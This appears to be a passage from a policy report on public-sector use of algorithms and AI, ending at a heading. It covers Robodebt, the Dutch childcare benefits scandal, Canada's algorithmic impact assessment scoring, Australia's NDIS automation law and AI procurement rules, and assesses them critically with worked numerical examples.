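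The comparison should include simpler options that don't use AI. For example, text reminders might cost the housing agency £50,000 a year and halve its 4,000 overpayments, which cost £2,000 each. A learned scoring system, with caseworkers checking the cases it flags, might cost £1 million and cut overpayments to 1,000. The system would save £6 million compared with the present process, but only £2 million more than the reminders, for an extra £950,000. Some of the people it flags will also have done nothing wrong. The agency may still want the system, but the case for it is much weaker once reminders are considered. M-25-21 calls only for a comparison with existing processes, so an American agency could leave the reminders out.

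The figures in such a comparison are usually guesses until someone tries the system. McNeese suggests piloting it in one part of the organisation, with criteria for judging whether it helps, and asking employees what they think. CDT wants agencies to revisit the decision to use AI throughout development. This is sensible, but hard after a minister has announced the project.

### Robodebt

Robodebt had no legal basis, and government lawyers had warned about this before it began. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had understated their earnings while on welfare benefits. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. Where the two differed and the recipient supplied no other evidence, the software spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights, usually 26, and calculated a debt from the result.

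The table shows the effect on someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job and claimed benefits from January.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings reported to the welfare agency | Not on benefits | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

This person reported everything correctly, but the averaging still produced A$13,000 of apparently undeclared income, and the agency demanded some of the benefit back. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but most people on working-age benefits don't.

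The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officials had previously sought payslips or contacted employers before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, the agency sent a letter and the recipient had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. People who did not answer, including some who never received the letter, were given a debt based on averaged income.

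Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law. When tribunal members later rejected averaged debts in individual cases, the government did not stop the scheme or appeal, which would have risked a binding ruling. An outside law firm reached the same conclusion as the department's lawyers in a 2018 draft, but the department never had it finalised. The government conceded that such a debt was invalid only in November 2019, when a recipient took the matter to the Federal Court.

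The court later counted at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. Santow and Sacher (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) round the number affected up to half a million and put the eventual cost to taxpayers at about A$2 billion. They also say the scheme contributed to self-harm in some cases.

A cost comparison alone would not have revealed that Robodebt enforced an unlawful rule. Robodebt looked much better than the old process because it raised far more debts with far fewer staff, and its business case counted every unlawful debt as a saving. Better software, such as a machine-learning system, would have enforced the same rule if given the same instructions.

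### The case for automating more

An agency that rejects an AI system still relies on human officials, who can be slow, inconsistent and biased. The best-known evidence of inconsistency comes from American immigration courts. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the applicants could hardly explain a gap that large, so for many of them the outcome depended more on which judge they were assigned than on anything they could say.

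In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai argue that the fair comparison is between software and the officials an agency actually employs. Critics, they say, compare software with an ideal official who is attentive, impartial and never tired. Human judgment is known to suffer from poor memory, fatigue and prejudice, and an agency that refuses a better tool is choosing to keep those defects.

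The strongest quantitative support comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions that used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, then tested it on cases not used in training.

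Testing the model was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. The researchers used the fact that judges receive cases more or less at random, yet some release many more people than others. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, because records showed whether those people had appeared. The model then picked the riskiest of them to jail until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge. If the model picked better than the stricter judge, fewer of the remaining defendants would miss court than of those the stricter judge had released.

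The working-paper version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* reports that the model, by choosing better than judges which defendants to jail, could have reduced the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime, or crime by about a quarter with no more people in jail. Black and Hispanic defendants would also have made up a smaller share of those jailed. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. One explanation the researchers give for the judges' mistakes is that judges react to details that carry no information about risk.

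### What the bail study leaves open

"Crime" in those headline figures mainly means missing a court date, because that is what the model predicted. This was a reasonable choice in New York, where failure to appear is the only legal basis for the release decision in non-felony cases, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a policy digest from the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance. A judge who jails someone there for seeming disrespectful is making a legal error that the model avoids. Where judges must by law also consider danger to the public or the effect of jail on a defendant's children, a good prediction of missed court dates covers only part of the decision.

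Few government decisions are as easy to model as bail. In an asylum case, the legal question is whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and databases record only what past judges decided, not the true answer. A model trained on the Miami decisions might treat all Colombians alike, which would be a real improvement on results that depend on the judge, but it couldn't learn whether the judge who granted 5% of their claims or the one who granted 88% was closer to the truth. A benefits model has a milder version of this problem. It can learn who resembles the people investigators caught before, but the law requires deciding whether this person was entitled to this payment.

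The people who bear the errors may also have no way to reveal them. Courts record when a released defendant misses a hearing, but a defendant wrongly jailed because of a model's prediction never gets the chance to appear and prove it wrong. The 42% reduction would keep many people out of jail, but some defendants whom judges now release would be jailed instead. In benefits, an agency that gives a missed overpayment and a wrongly flagged household the same weight in training is treating the two errors as equally serious.

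How a prediction is used matters as much as its accuracy. *AI in public policy*, Weal's essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, contrasts systems that control access to support with systems that connect people to it. The second kind seems less risky to him. A model that searches tax and benefit records for households missing out on an allowance can make as many mistakes as a fraud model, but its typical mistake is an unnecessary letter.

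Coglianese and Lai are right about the comparison, and it often favours software. But the bail result comes from a simulation of a model acting alone on one well-defined prediction. An agency cannot use that result to justify a different tool for a different decision, and has to produce its own evidence.

### Evidence first, then approval

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes that agencies justify in writing any use of an algorithm in a high-stakes decision before adopting it. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, even with a human reviewer. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they make faulty systems seem legitimate. He would therefore also require the agency to provide evidence that any reviewer it plans to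 rely on can oversee the algorithm effectively and that the algorithm improves the reviewer's decisions.

The agency then publishes its justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the justification has passed public review and been approved. Green wants the public involved partly to catch technical errors, but also because the choice to automate is political. Frontline services have to treat people alike and also respond to each person's circumstances, and there is no objectively correct balance between the two. Automating a decision usually shifts the balance towards uniformity, and a procurement team has no special claim to make that choice. Approval might come from a city council vote after a hearing or, for a national benefit, a parliamentary vote on the particular use.

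In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, June 2026), Ozer and Hirsch raise a similar concern about American state governments. They think too many state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits without question and move straight to how to introduce it. Under their people-first process, officials first decide whether to use AI at all. The process is based on fairness, accountability, evidence and the inclusion of the people concerned, and it is meant to cover every AI decision in a state. Because states have different laws and institutions, Ozer and Hirsch offer a range of mechanisms for carrying it out and ways to check that officials follow it. The proposal is more adaptable than Green's, but a governor could probably satisfy it without giving anyone outside the executive the power to reject a use of AI.

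Both proposals come late for many systems. Ozer and Hirsch cite a survey in which 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available by 2024. An agency already using AI tools would have to justify them after its staff and budgets had come to depend on them.

The main objection to reviewing whether a task should use AI is that the review causes delay. In M-25-21, OMB tells US agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let agency heads delegate the acceptance of risk so that they can act quickly. If a system would reduce the housing agency's wrongful stops from 2,000 a year to 500, about 750 more people would wrongly lose £2,000 each during a six-month review. The harm to them is as real as the harm a bad system would cause, but nobody holds an inquiry into it.

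But the 750 exist only if the system performs as promised, which is what the review is meant to check. Green's procedure is for high-stakes decisions, so a tool that sorts the post or renews an allowance automatically need not wait for it. An agency can also run a candidate system alongside its caseworkers during the review, comparing the results without acting on them. Skipping a review to save time can also be expensive, as with Robodebt, which started quickly and which Australia was still paying for years after it stopped.

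The objection is partly right. Approval can stall because of an election or a hostile committee rather than doubts about the evidence, and an agency with a poor existing service may welcome the excuse not to change it. A review should therefore have a deadline, and the agency should have to publish the error rate of its present process next to that of the proposed one, so that the caseworkers' 2,000 wrongful stops do not go unexamined again.

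### The Australian disability insurance dispute

Parliaments can also approve automation before there is any evidence on which to judge it. Australia's bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which lets computers make "evaluative determinations", became law in August 2026, less than three weeks before Kate Chaney introduced her bill to restrict such automation.

The government defends the power as narrower than it sounds. According to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme must authorise the program in writing, then issue a "standard operating procedure" for each evaluative decision. The procedure works as a decision tree in which some circumstances always lead to a yes and others always lead to a no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer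 to establish, and anyone who fits none of them goes to a human. The department gives the example of a claim for cheap assistive equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

On this account, the chief executive, not the computer, exercises discretion, and does so once, in advance, for everyone whose case matches the decision tree. Bovens and Zouridis observed the same shift in Dutch student grants, where discretion passed from the caseworker to the system's designers. The Australian version at least identifies a senior official as the person exercising discretion and requires the rules to be published. Where the law requires a decision notice, people also learn from it that a computer acted.

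By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions. But Brennan and colleagues, of the Human Technology Institute at UTS, told a Senate inquiry that express permission to automate discretionary decisions was, to their knowledge, "unprecedented in Australian law". The decisions covered include what support a disabled person needs and how much money they get for it. The responsible minister can allow automation under further provisions of the scheme. Parliament can strike down such an addition, but it cannot veto the operating procedures, which contain the actual rules.

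They also objected to how a computer's decisions are corrected. Only the chief executive may replace one with a better decision, and the Act forbids delegating that power to staff, so a caseworker who sees an obvious mistake cannot fix it. The chief executive does not have to consider every request, so Brennan and colleagues describe the disabled person as "a supplicant". The department replies that existing rights of review apply to a computer's decision as they would to the chief executive's. But people must know about those rights and have the energy to use them, and by then the wrong decision has taken effect.

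Brennan and colleagues proposed an amendment that would have resolved much of the dispute. It would have banned automating discretion except where the result clearly benefits the person. The exception would cover the department's equipment claim but not a decision tree whose branches end in refusal, which the Act allows. In May, they complained that every example in the original explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The August version uses an approval as its example, but the change does not limit what the chief executive can automate.

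The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations (AFDO) went further and asked for the whole automation part to be removed. Its *Supplementary Submission to the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee Inquiry* (2026) quotes the Greens' observation that every witness at the public hearings opposed the bill in its existing form. Parliament's human rights committee was worried specifically about the computer programs, because a wrong decision could do serious harm. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish each operating procedure before making it. In its text, AFDO sets the notice period at seven days and asks for formats that disabled people can read.

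The automation part of the bill otherwise survived, as none of the Senate's amendments of 18 August listed in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation. One amendment addresses a fault familiar from Robodebt by requiring the agency to tell people why it believes they owe money and to give participants 28 days to respond. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill that day by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting. She treats the absences as a scandal, although Australian parties often pair absent senators so that the result stays the same. She also writes that the bill removes the right of appeal, which is a stronger claim than the bill's text supports.

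The House agreed on 19 August and the Governor-General signed the bill the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. The automation powers would start seven days after signature under the timetable in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced.

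The vote met Green's demand for democratic approval in form only, because Parliament had no tested system to examine. The government had said it was leaving some provisions off the list because the relevant systems might still be in design. Brennan and colleagues replied that whether automation is appropriate depends largely on whether the particular system works, so a government should not have the power until it can show this. An agency using the new Act could still voluntarily test each system first, publish the results with each draft procedure, and give people more than a week to respond.

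### AI in making policy

Governments also use AI to work out what a policy should be, before there are any individual cases to decide. The agency at stake here belongs to the public, who want to influence the policy, and to ministers, who have to choose it. A leading example is sorting the responses to public consultations. Freeguard, in *Definitions, digital, and distance*, another essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, quotes an estimate from the UK government's Incubator for AI that 30,000 responses occupy about 25 analysts for three months. Some consultations attract many more. The Incubator has built a tool that finds patterns in the responses so that public servants can spend their time understanding them.

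The tool could strengthen the public's influence, since an analyst reading the four-hundredth response of the month may be too tired to read it well. But it could also weaken that influence in ways that are hard to notice. If the housing agency consulted on sending all its letters electronically, thousands of people might send in a campaign group's template, while one hostel manager explains that her residents share a single computer. A summary that ranks themes by frequency would put her point last, though she may be the only person who noticed who would lose their allowance. The minister would then decide without knowing this. An agency can reduce this risk by having analysts read the unusual responses in full and by linking every theme in the summary to the original texts.

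Freeguard says people might write for the machine, as companies write web pages for search engines. Organised groups would learn the technique sooner than hostel managers. He also doubts that faster sorting would address the main weakness of consultations, which is that responses tend to come from the people who are easiest to reach. Some software, such as Pol.is, tries to do more than sort responses. Pol.is, which Taiwan has used alongside in-person meetings, groups participants by their opinions and looks for statements on which the groups agree. Other remedies need no AI, such as the face-to-face panels in which the London borough of Camden wrote its data charter with residents.

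Ministers can also lose agency, mostly by giving it up. Weal thinks AI could help connect evidence that departments hold separately, for example on housing and health, and predict what a policy might do. But he warns against expecting datasets to settle moral choices and difficult trade-offs. A model might estimate that moving £10 million from housing allowances to job training would raise employment by a certain amount. The minister, who can be questioned in parliament, should decide whether that is worth some families losing their homes.

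## Assessing the consequences for the people affected

An agency that decides AI suits a task still has to find out how a particular system would affect people. An *impact assessment* is a written study, completed before the system is used, of whom it may harm, how badly, and what will reduce the harm. Official templates run to dozens of questions, but the most useful part is a one-page estimate of how many people the system will make mistakes about, who they are, and what the agency will do to them because of those mistakes.

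### Counting the people a system gets wrong

Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% commit fraud. A vendor offers a screening tool that catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Innocent | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

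The screen wrongly flags only one innocent claimant in twenty, yet three quarters of the people it flags are innocent (false positives), because innocent claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to one. The vendor could truthfully advertise 94.7% accuracy, since the screen classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 people correctly, but a screen that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

The effect on the 4,900 innocent households depends on what the agency does with a flag. If an official checks the file against payroll records, most of the households will never notice. The checks mainly take staff time. At an hour per file, they would take 6,500 hours a year, the work of about four full-time officials. But if the agency suspends payments during a two-month investigation, a household that receives £800 a month goes without £1,600, and the 4,900 households together go without £7.84 million. The agency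 will repay the money, but that doesn't reverse an eviction. If one in twenty of these households fell far enough behind on rent to face eviction, that would be 245 households.

The screen is equally accurate in both cases, so the agency can learn almost nothing about the harm from its accuracy. Nor can it learn who the 4,900 are. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants were born abroad, and fraud is as common and as likely to be caught among them as among everyone else. If the screen wrongly flags 23% of innocent claimants born abroad and 3% of the others, it still flags 4,900 innocent people and its accuracy is still 94.7%. But 2,254 of those people come from a tenth of the caseload. An agency that never breaks its results down by group won't discover this, and neither will the claimants, because each sees only one letter.

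### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay childcare benefit to which they were mostly or entirely entitled. The benefit covered much of the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share, or whose contract lacked a signature, could lose the benefit for the whole year instead of just the disputed part. Debts often reached tens of thousands of euros, and the administration refused normal payment plans to parents it considered deliberately or grossly at fault. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, when it accepted that the law allowed smaller ones.

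From 2013 the administration also used a machine-learning system to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the system's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Entitlement depended on lawful residence, not nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the files received no explanation of why a parent's application had scored highly, so they did not know what to investigate.

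Parents could also lose their payments without being selected by the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the payments of the parents who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman described the treatment of 232 such families as disproportionately harsh. When the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, the usual estimate was about 26,000 affected parents. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for redress, and the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

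Removing nationality from the model would have distributed the flags more fairly, but a flagged family with a missing receipt could still have lost a year's allowance. Assessing only the software would therefore have missed most of the harm. An official could have described the model as low-risk because it only selected which files a colleague opened. Assessors needed to trace what would happen to an honest family from the flag to the repayment demand, and ask how many such families there would be and whether they could recover.

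### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canada's questionnaire for federal departments produces one of four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures a department takes to manage it. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again before the system goes into use to confirm that the answers match what it built. The department publishes the second set of results.

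The risk questions are worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The raw score is the sum of these points. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80% of them (62 points), it deducts 15% from the raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level, which determines what the department has to do.

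| Level | Share of maximum | Approximate points | Peer review before launch | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | Up to 42 | None | A general account of the system, published online |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 43–84 | At least one expert | Also reasons for each person refused a benefit or service |
| III, high | 51–75% | 85–126 | At least one expert | As for level II |
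| IV, very high | 76–100% | 127–169 | At least two experts, with separate reports | As for level II |

The peer review column follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The explanation column follows its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments it adopted in 2025. In that draft, departments must also study how a system at level II or above affects different groups, by sex, age, disability and race where data exist. Staff training becomes more technical as the level rises, and from level III a human must make the final decision. Under the directive's 2023 text, the department's most senior official also had to approve level III systems, and the Treasury Board had to approve level IV systems.

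The deduction can change the level of a system near a boundary. A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56%, which is level III. The 62nd mitigation point lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which is level II, so a single point can decide whether a person must make the final decision. A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points and the other 67 are enough.

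In practice the deduction may matter less than this suggests. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an assistant that Canada's procurement and payroll department built for staff who correct federal employees' pay. The deduction lowered the assistant's score from 54 to 46 out of the 126 points then available, but it was at level II either way. IRCC (2023), the immigration department, scored a tool for sorting work permit applications at 52. The tool missed the deduction by two mitigation points, but the deduction would not have changed its level. A newer tool for study permit extensions had a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). On the current scale, the deduction lowers its score from 34% to 29%, which is still level II.

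The weights are a bigger problem, because data questions carry more points than impact questions, even though the number of databases a system uses matters little to someone who loses a home because of it. A system that scored all 52 impact points and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, or level II. No real system would score that way, because one that can ruin people's lives nearly always uses personal data too. But the level still measures how complicated and sensitive a project is as much as how badly it could hurt someone.

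Departments also have to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a team that has never checked whether a decision's effects are reversible gets the same points as a team that has found that they are reversible.

### A published assessment worked through

Employment Insurance is Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about an old claim, such as a corrected employment record, an officer recalculates the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise each year, and more than 1.7 million did during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the files in the "no change" group so officers could concentrate on the rest.

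The department used an older version of the questionnaire, with a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, and scored the system as follows.

| Area | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, service would be late or inefficient |
| Algorithm | 0 | Not secret and not hard to explain |
| Type of decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 2 for partial automation, and 1 for each of seven effects rated at the minimum |
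| Data | 18 | Personal information, several data sources, links to other IT systems |
| Raw score | 30 | |

The department earned 29 of the 46 mitigation points, or 63%, which was too few to qualify for a deduction. The system scored 30 out of 126, or 24%, which put it at level I. The department therefore had no duty to commission a peer review, study the effects on different groups or notify claimants.

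Three more points would have raised the score to 26%, which is level II. The department would have received three points for answering "yes" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, but it answered "no". Employment and Social Development Canada had answered "yes" to the same question in an earlier assessment of a one-off version of the model, which came out at level II. The two assessments used different editions of the questionnaire, so their totals aren't comparable, but unemployment benefits had not become noticeably less contentious between them.

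Some of the other answers are also hard to accept. The department scored the model as easy to explain, but reported under mitigation that the model could not produce reasons for its recommendations. It answered that the clients, people who had lost their jobs, were not particularly vulnerable. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload to justify its ratings for both rights and dignity. It consulted nobody outside the federal government.

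The most important missing figure is the number of underpaid people whose files the department would close. Both assessments cite 90% accuracy for identifying claims with no change. But the earlier one also puts the chance that a recalculation changes anything at about 10%, so closing every file unread would be right about 90% of the time. If the 90% accuracy means that nine in ten closed files needed no change, the model is no better than closing every file unread. If it means that the model finds nine in ten of the files that need no change, the figure doesn't show how many underpaid claimants are among the closed files.

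The earlier assessment estimates that such a mistake costs the claimant $300 in the median case and $900 on average, but the later one omits these amounts. If the department wrongly closed even 1% of a year's 300,000 files, 3,000 people would lose a total of $2.7 million, assuming the average loss.

The plan did include two safeguards. Officers would check a random sample of the "no change" files by hand, which could supply the missing figure if the department published the results. They would also recalculate the benefit of anyone who enquired, but this helps few people at level I, because someone who doesn't know that a model closed their file has no reason to ask about it. The system may still have been worthwhile, since a backlog also delays money for people who are owed it, but the published answers don't contain enough information to tell.

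### American, European and Dutch assessments

M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal use of AI, requires a written document in seven parts instead of a score. The agency must describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessing it. The section on effects must cover "using or not using AI", so it also includes harm done by the existing service. The last two parts are the results of an independent review and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

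The reviewer must work in the agency but must not have helped to develop the system. Vought requires the agency to include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and to show them to the person who will sign. The signature makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody decided. But the reviewer cannot block the system. Vought also encourages agencies to have risk accepted by officials accountable for the "mission outcome" of the AI use, who will often be the people who most want the system to go ahead.

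A Chief AI Officer can also waive any of the minimum practices, including the assessment, if compliance would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum does not similarly require the agency to publish the assessment.

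Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires public bodies to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before first using most high-risk systems. The body describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms those groups face. It also explains how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The body then sends the results to a national regulator, but needs neither independent review nor approval before going ahead. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the assessment in an EU database, although entries on migration and policing go into a section the public can't see.

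The Dutch human rights assessment (IAMA in Dutch) is closer to a structured argument. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry, which published it in 2021, after the childcare scandal. A team of managers, lawyers, data specialists and others works through why the agency wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how officials will act on the output.

The final part of the IAMA covers fundamental rights. The team identifies each right the algorithm affects and any specific law that protects it, then judges how serious the interference is. It states the algorithm's goal, asks whether the algorithm would achieve it and whether a less intrusive method would do, and weighs the goal against the interference. For the Dutch risk model, the team would have had to defend using nationality when a check on lawful residence was available. It would also have had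 to ask whether catching some fraud justified the loss of a year's allowance over a missing signature. The IAMA produces no score, so a team can't reach an acceptable total by collecting points for audit logs, though it can still persuade itself of a favourable answer. In 2022 the Dutch lower house called on the government to make such an assessment compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or help make decisions about them.

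| | Canada | US M-25-21 | EU AI Act, Article 27 | Dutch IAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Scored questionnaire | Seven-part document | Six-part description | Guided team discussion |
| Outside check | Peer review from level II | Reviewer inside the agency | None before use; the regulator receives the results | None built in |
| Compares with alternatives | Asks whether the department considered non-automated ones | With existing processes only | No | Yes, including less intrusive methods |
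| Public sees | Full answers | No duty to publish the assessment | A summary, except for migration and policing | Depends on the agency |

### Do departments mark their own work too kindly?

In all four systems, the agency that wants the software writes the assessment. Critics object that such assessments are self-scored, come too late to change anything and rarely stop a project. The Employment Insurance and payroll assistant cases both support the first complaint. For the payroll assistant, PSPC rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but explained the rating by the staff's improved job satisfaction. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as little or none, although the people in the backlog were federal employees whose pay was wrong. The project was still at the design stage and used synthetic data, which partly excuses these ratings. But the team evidently took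 "impact" to include benefits to its own colleagues.

The earlier Employment Insurance assessment describes a model that "has been used" to sort the backlog, which suggests that the team completed the form only after building and running the model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's problems.

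The officials who run the Canadian process call it a work in progress and have revised its criteria, requirements and scoring, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to complete the questionnaire with a team from several disciplines. This is sensible because a caseworker is more likely than a programmer to know what a family does when a payment doesn't arrive.

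It is harder to establish whether assessments stop projects. No score on the Canadian questionnaire prohibits a system, because even level IV only adds requirements. But departments publish their final results shortly before launch, so a project dropped because of an early assessment may never appear in the record. The published assessments therefore cannot show how many projects were dropped this way. In the best-known case of a government dropping a system on evidence of this kind, Amsterdam abandoned its welfare fraud model after a live pilot.

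Assessments can also improve a system's design without stopping the project. The study permit tool can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse anyone, and it passes every other case to an officer, so its typical mistake is a delay. It is unclear whether the questionnaire led the immigration department to this approach, but having to write down what happens to a wrongly sorted applicant gives a team at least one occasion to consider such a design.

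Canada's main answer to the complaint about self-scoring is peer review. The Government of Canada tells reviewers to first check the department's answers against the evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The reviewer's report, or a plain-language summary, must be published before the system goes into use. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, for example, records that data scientists from the foreign ministry checked the immigration department's assessment of another work permit model. The government's guide advises against two departments reviewing each other's work, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

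This is a good answer for levels II to IV. At level I, nobody outside the project has to check the answers, so a department that scores itself too low also avoids the reviewer who would have noticed. The Employment Insurance model was three points below the threshold for level II. The Treasury Board could fix much of this problem by sending a random sample of level I assessments to reviewers and by scoring an unknown answer as the worst option instead of the best.

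Publication is the other check, because anyone can add up the Employment Insurance points and notice the repeated paragraph. If an American agency wrote an equally careless assessment under M-25-21 and chose not to publish it, probably only its own reviewer and the official who signed it would know.

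## Writing the priority into procurement and contracts

In an impact assessment, an agency may promise that officials can correct a system's mistakes and that claimants will get reasons. If the agency buys the system from a company, its ability to keep those promises depends on the contract. Suppose the hypothetical housing agency buys its overpayment score as an online service, and the contract entitles it only to a number between 0 and 100 for each recipient. A recipient with a score of 87 loses her allowance and asks why. Nobody decided that she should go without an answer, but the caseworker cannot see what produced the score because the agency did not buy that information. The agency's auditors have no right to test the model, and the supplier charges extra for any software change, including a button that would let the caseworker correct the score.

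An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, while several suppliers still want the work. After signing, it has to negotiate any missing right with the only company that can grant it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) sets rules for US federal agencies at each stage of a purchase. It applies to contracts solicited from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

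### Before the contract

Market research is the cheapest stage at which to discover that a product is unsuitable. OMB tells agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. The housing agency could ask each supplier to show what happens when the system flags an honest recipient, a caseworker corrects the mistake, the payment goes out and the file records who changed what. A supplier without a working override can't do this. Caseworkers should attend because they know which mistakes are common. OMB requires a team from several specialisms, but its examples, which range from budgeting to civil rights, don't include the officials who will use the system.

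Before inviting bids, a US agency also makes an initial judgment about whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, it must tell bidders when practicable, and tell them what documents they will have to provide for the impact assessment. A supplier that learns of this requirement only after winning the contract can refuse to provide the documents or charge extra for them.

The specification sets out what the agency wants the system to achieve. OMB encourages agencies to link payment to performance, and warns them to check that the measure reflects the outcome they want. If the housing agency paid £100 for every allowance stopped, the supplier would earn as much from a wrongful stop as from a correct one. Withholding payment for stops overturned on appeal would be little better, since many people never appeal.

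The way an agency scores bids can undo a good specification. Suppose price carries 60 points out of 100 and a working override carries five. The cheapest bid gets all 60 points for price, and the others get fewer, in inverse proportion to their price. One supplier offers the override for £1.1 million and scores 54.5 for price plus five, or 59.5. Another leaves it out, charges £1 million and scores 60. If the bids are otherwise equal, the second supplier wins, and the agency saves £100,000 but its officials lose the power to correct mistakes. The agency can avoid this by requiring the override in every bid instead of awarding points for it.

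Before choosing a supplier, the agency should test the systems on offer using its own cases. OMB requires testing "to the greatest extent practicable". For independent evaluations under the contract, it also requires data that the agency has defined, that the supplier cannot access, and that resemble the cases the system will handle. A supplier that has seen the test files can tune its product to pass. If the supplier hosts the system, its servers will receive the files, so the agency may need to run the test on government computers, which OMB suggests considering.

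The test files also need correct answers. Past decisions contain mistakes, so two caseworkers should decide each file separately, without seeing the system's result, and then settle any disagreement.

A random sample will usually contain too few people from small groups to reveal a higher error rate among them. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of honest recipients overall but 8% of those born abroad. A test on 1,000 honest recipients might include 100 born abroad, and the system would flag about eight of them. A system with a true rate of 5% could easily flag eight out of 100 by chance. In a sample of 1,000 honest recipients born abroad, the agency's system would flag about 80, while a system with a true rate of 5% would rarely flag more than 63. The agency therefore has to pick extra files from the groups it is worried about.

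### The clauses that protect people

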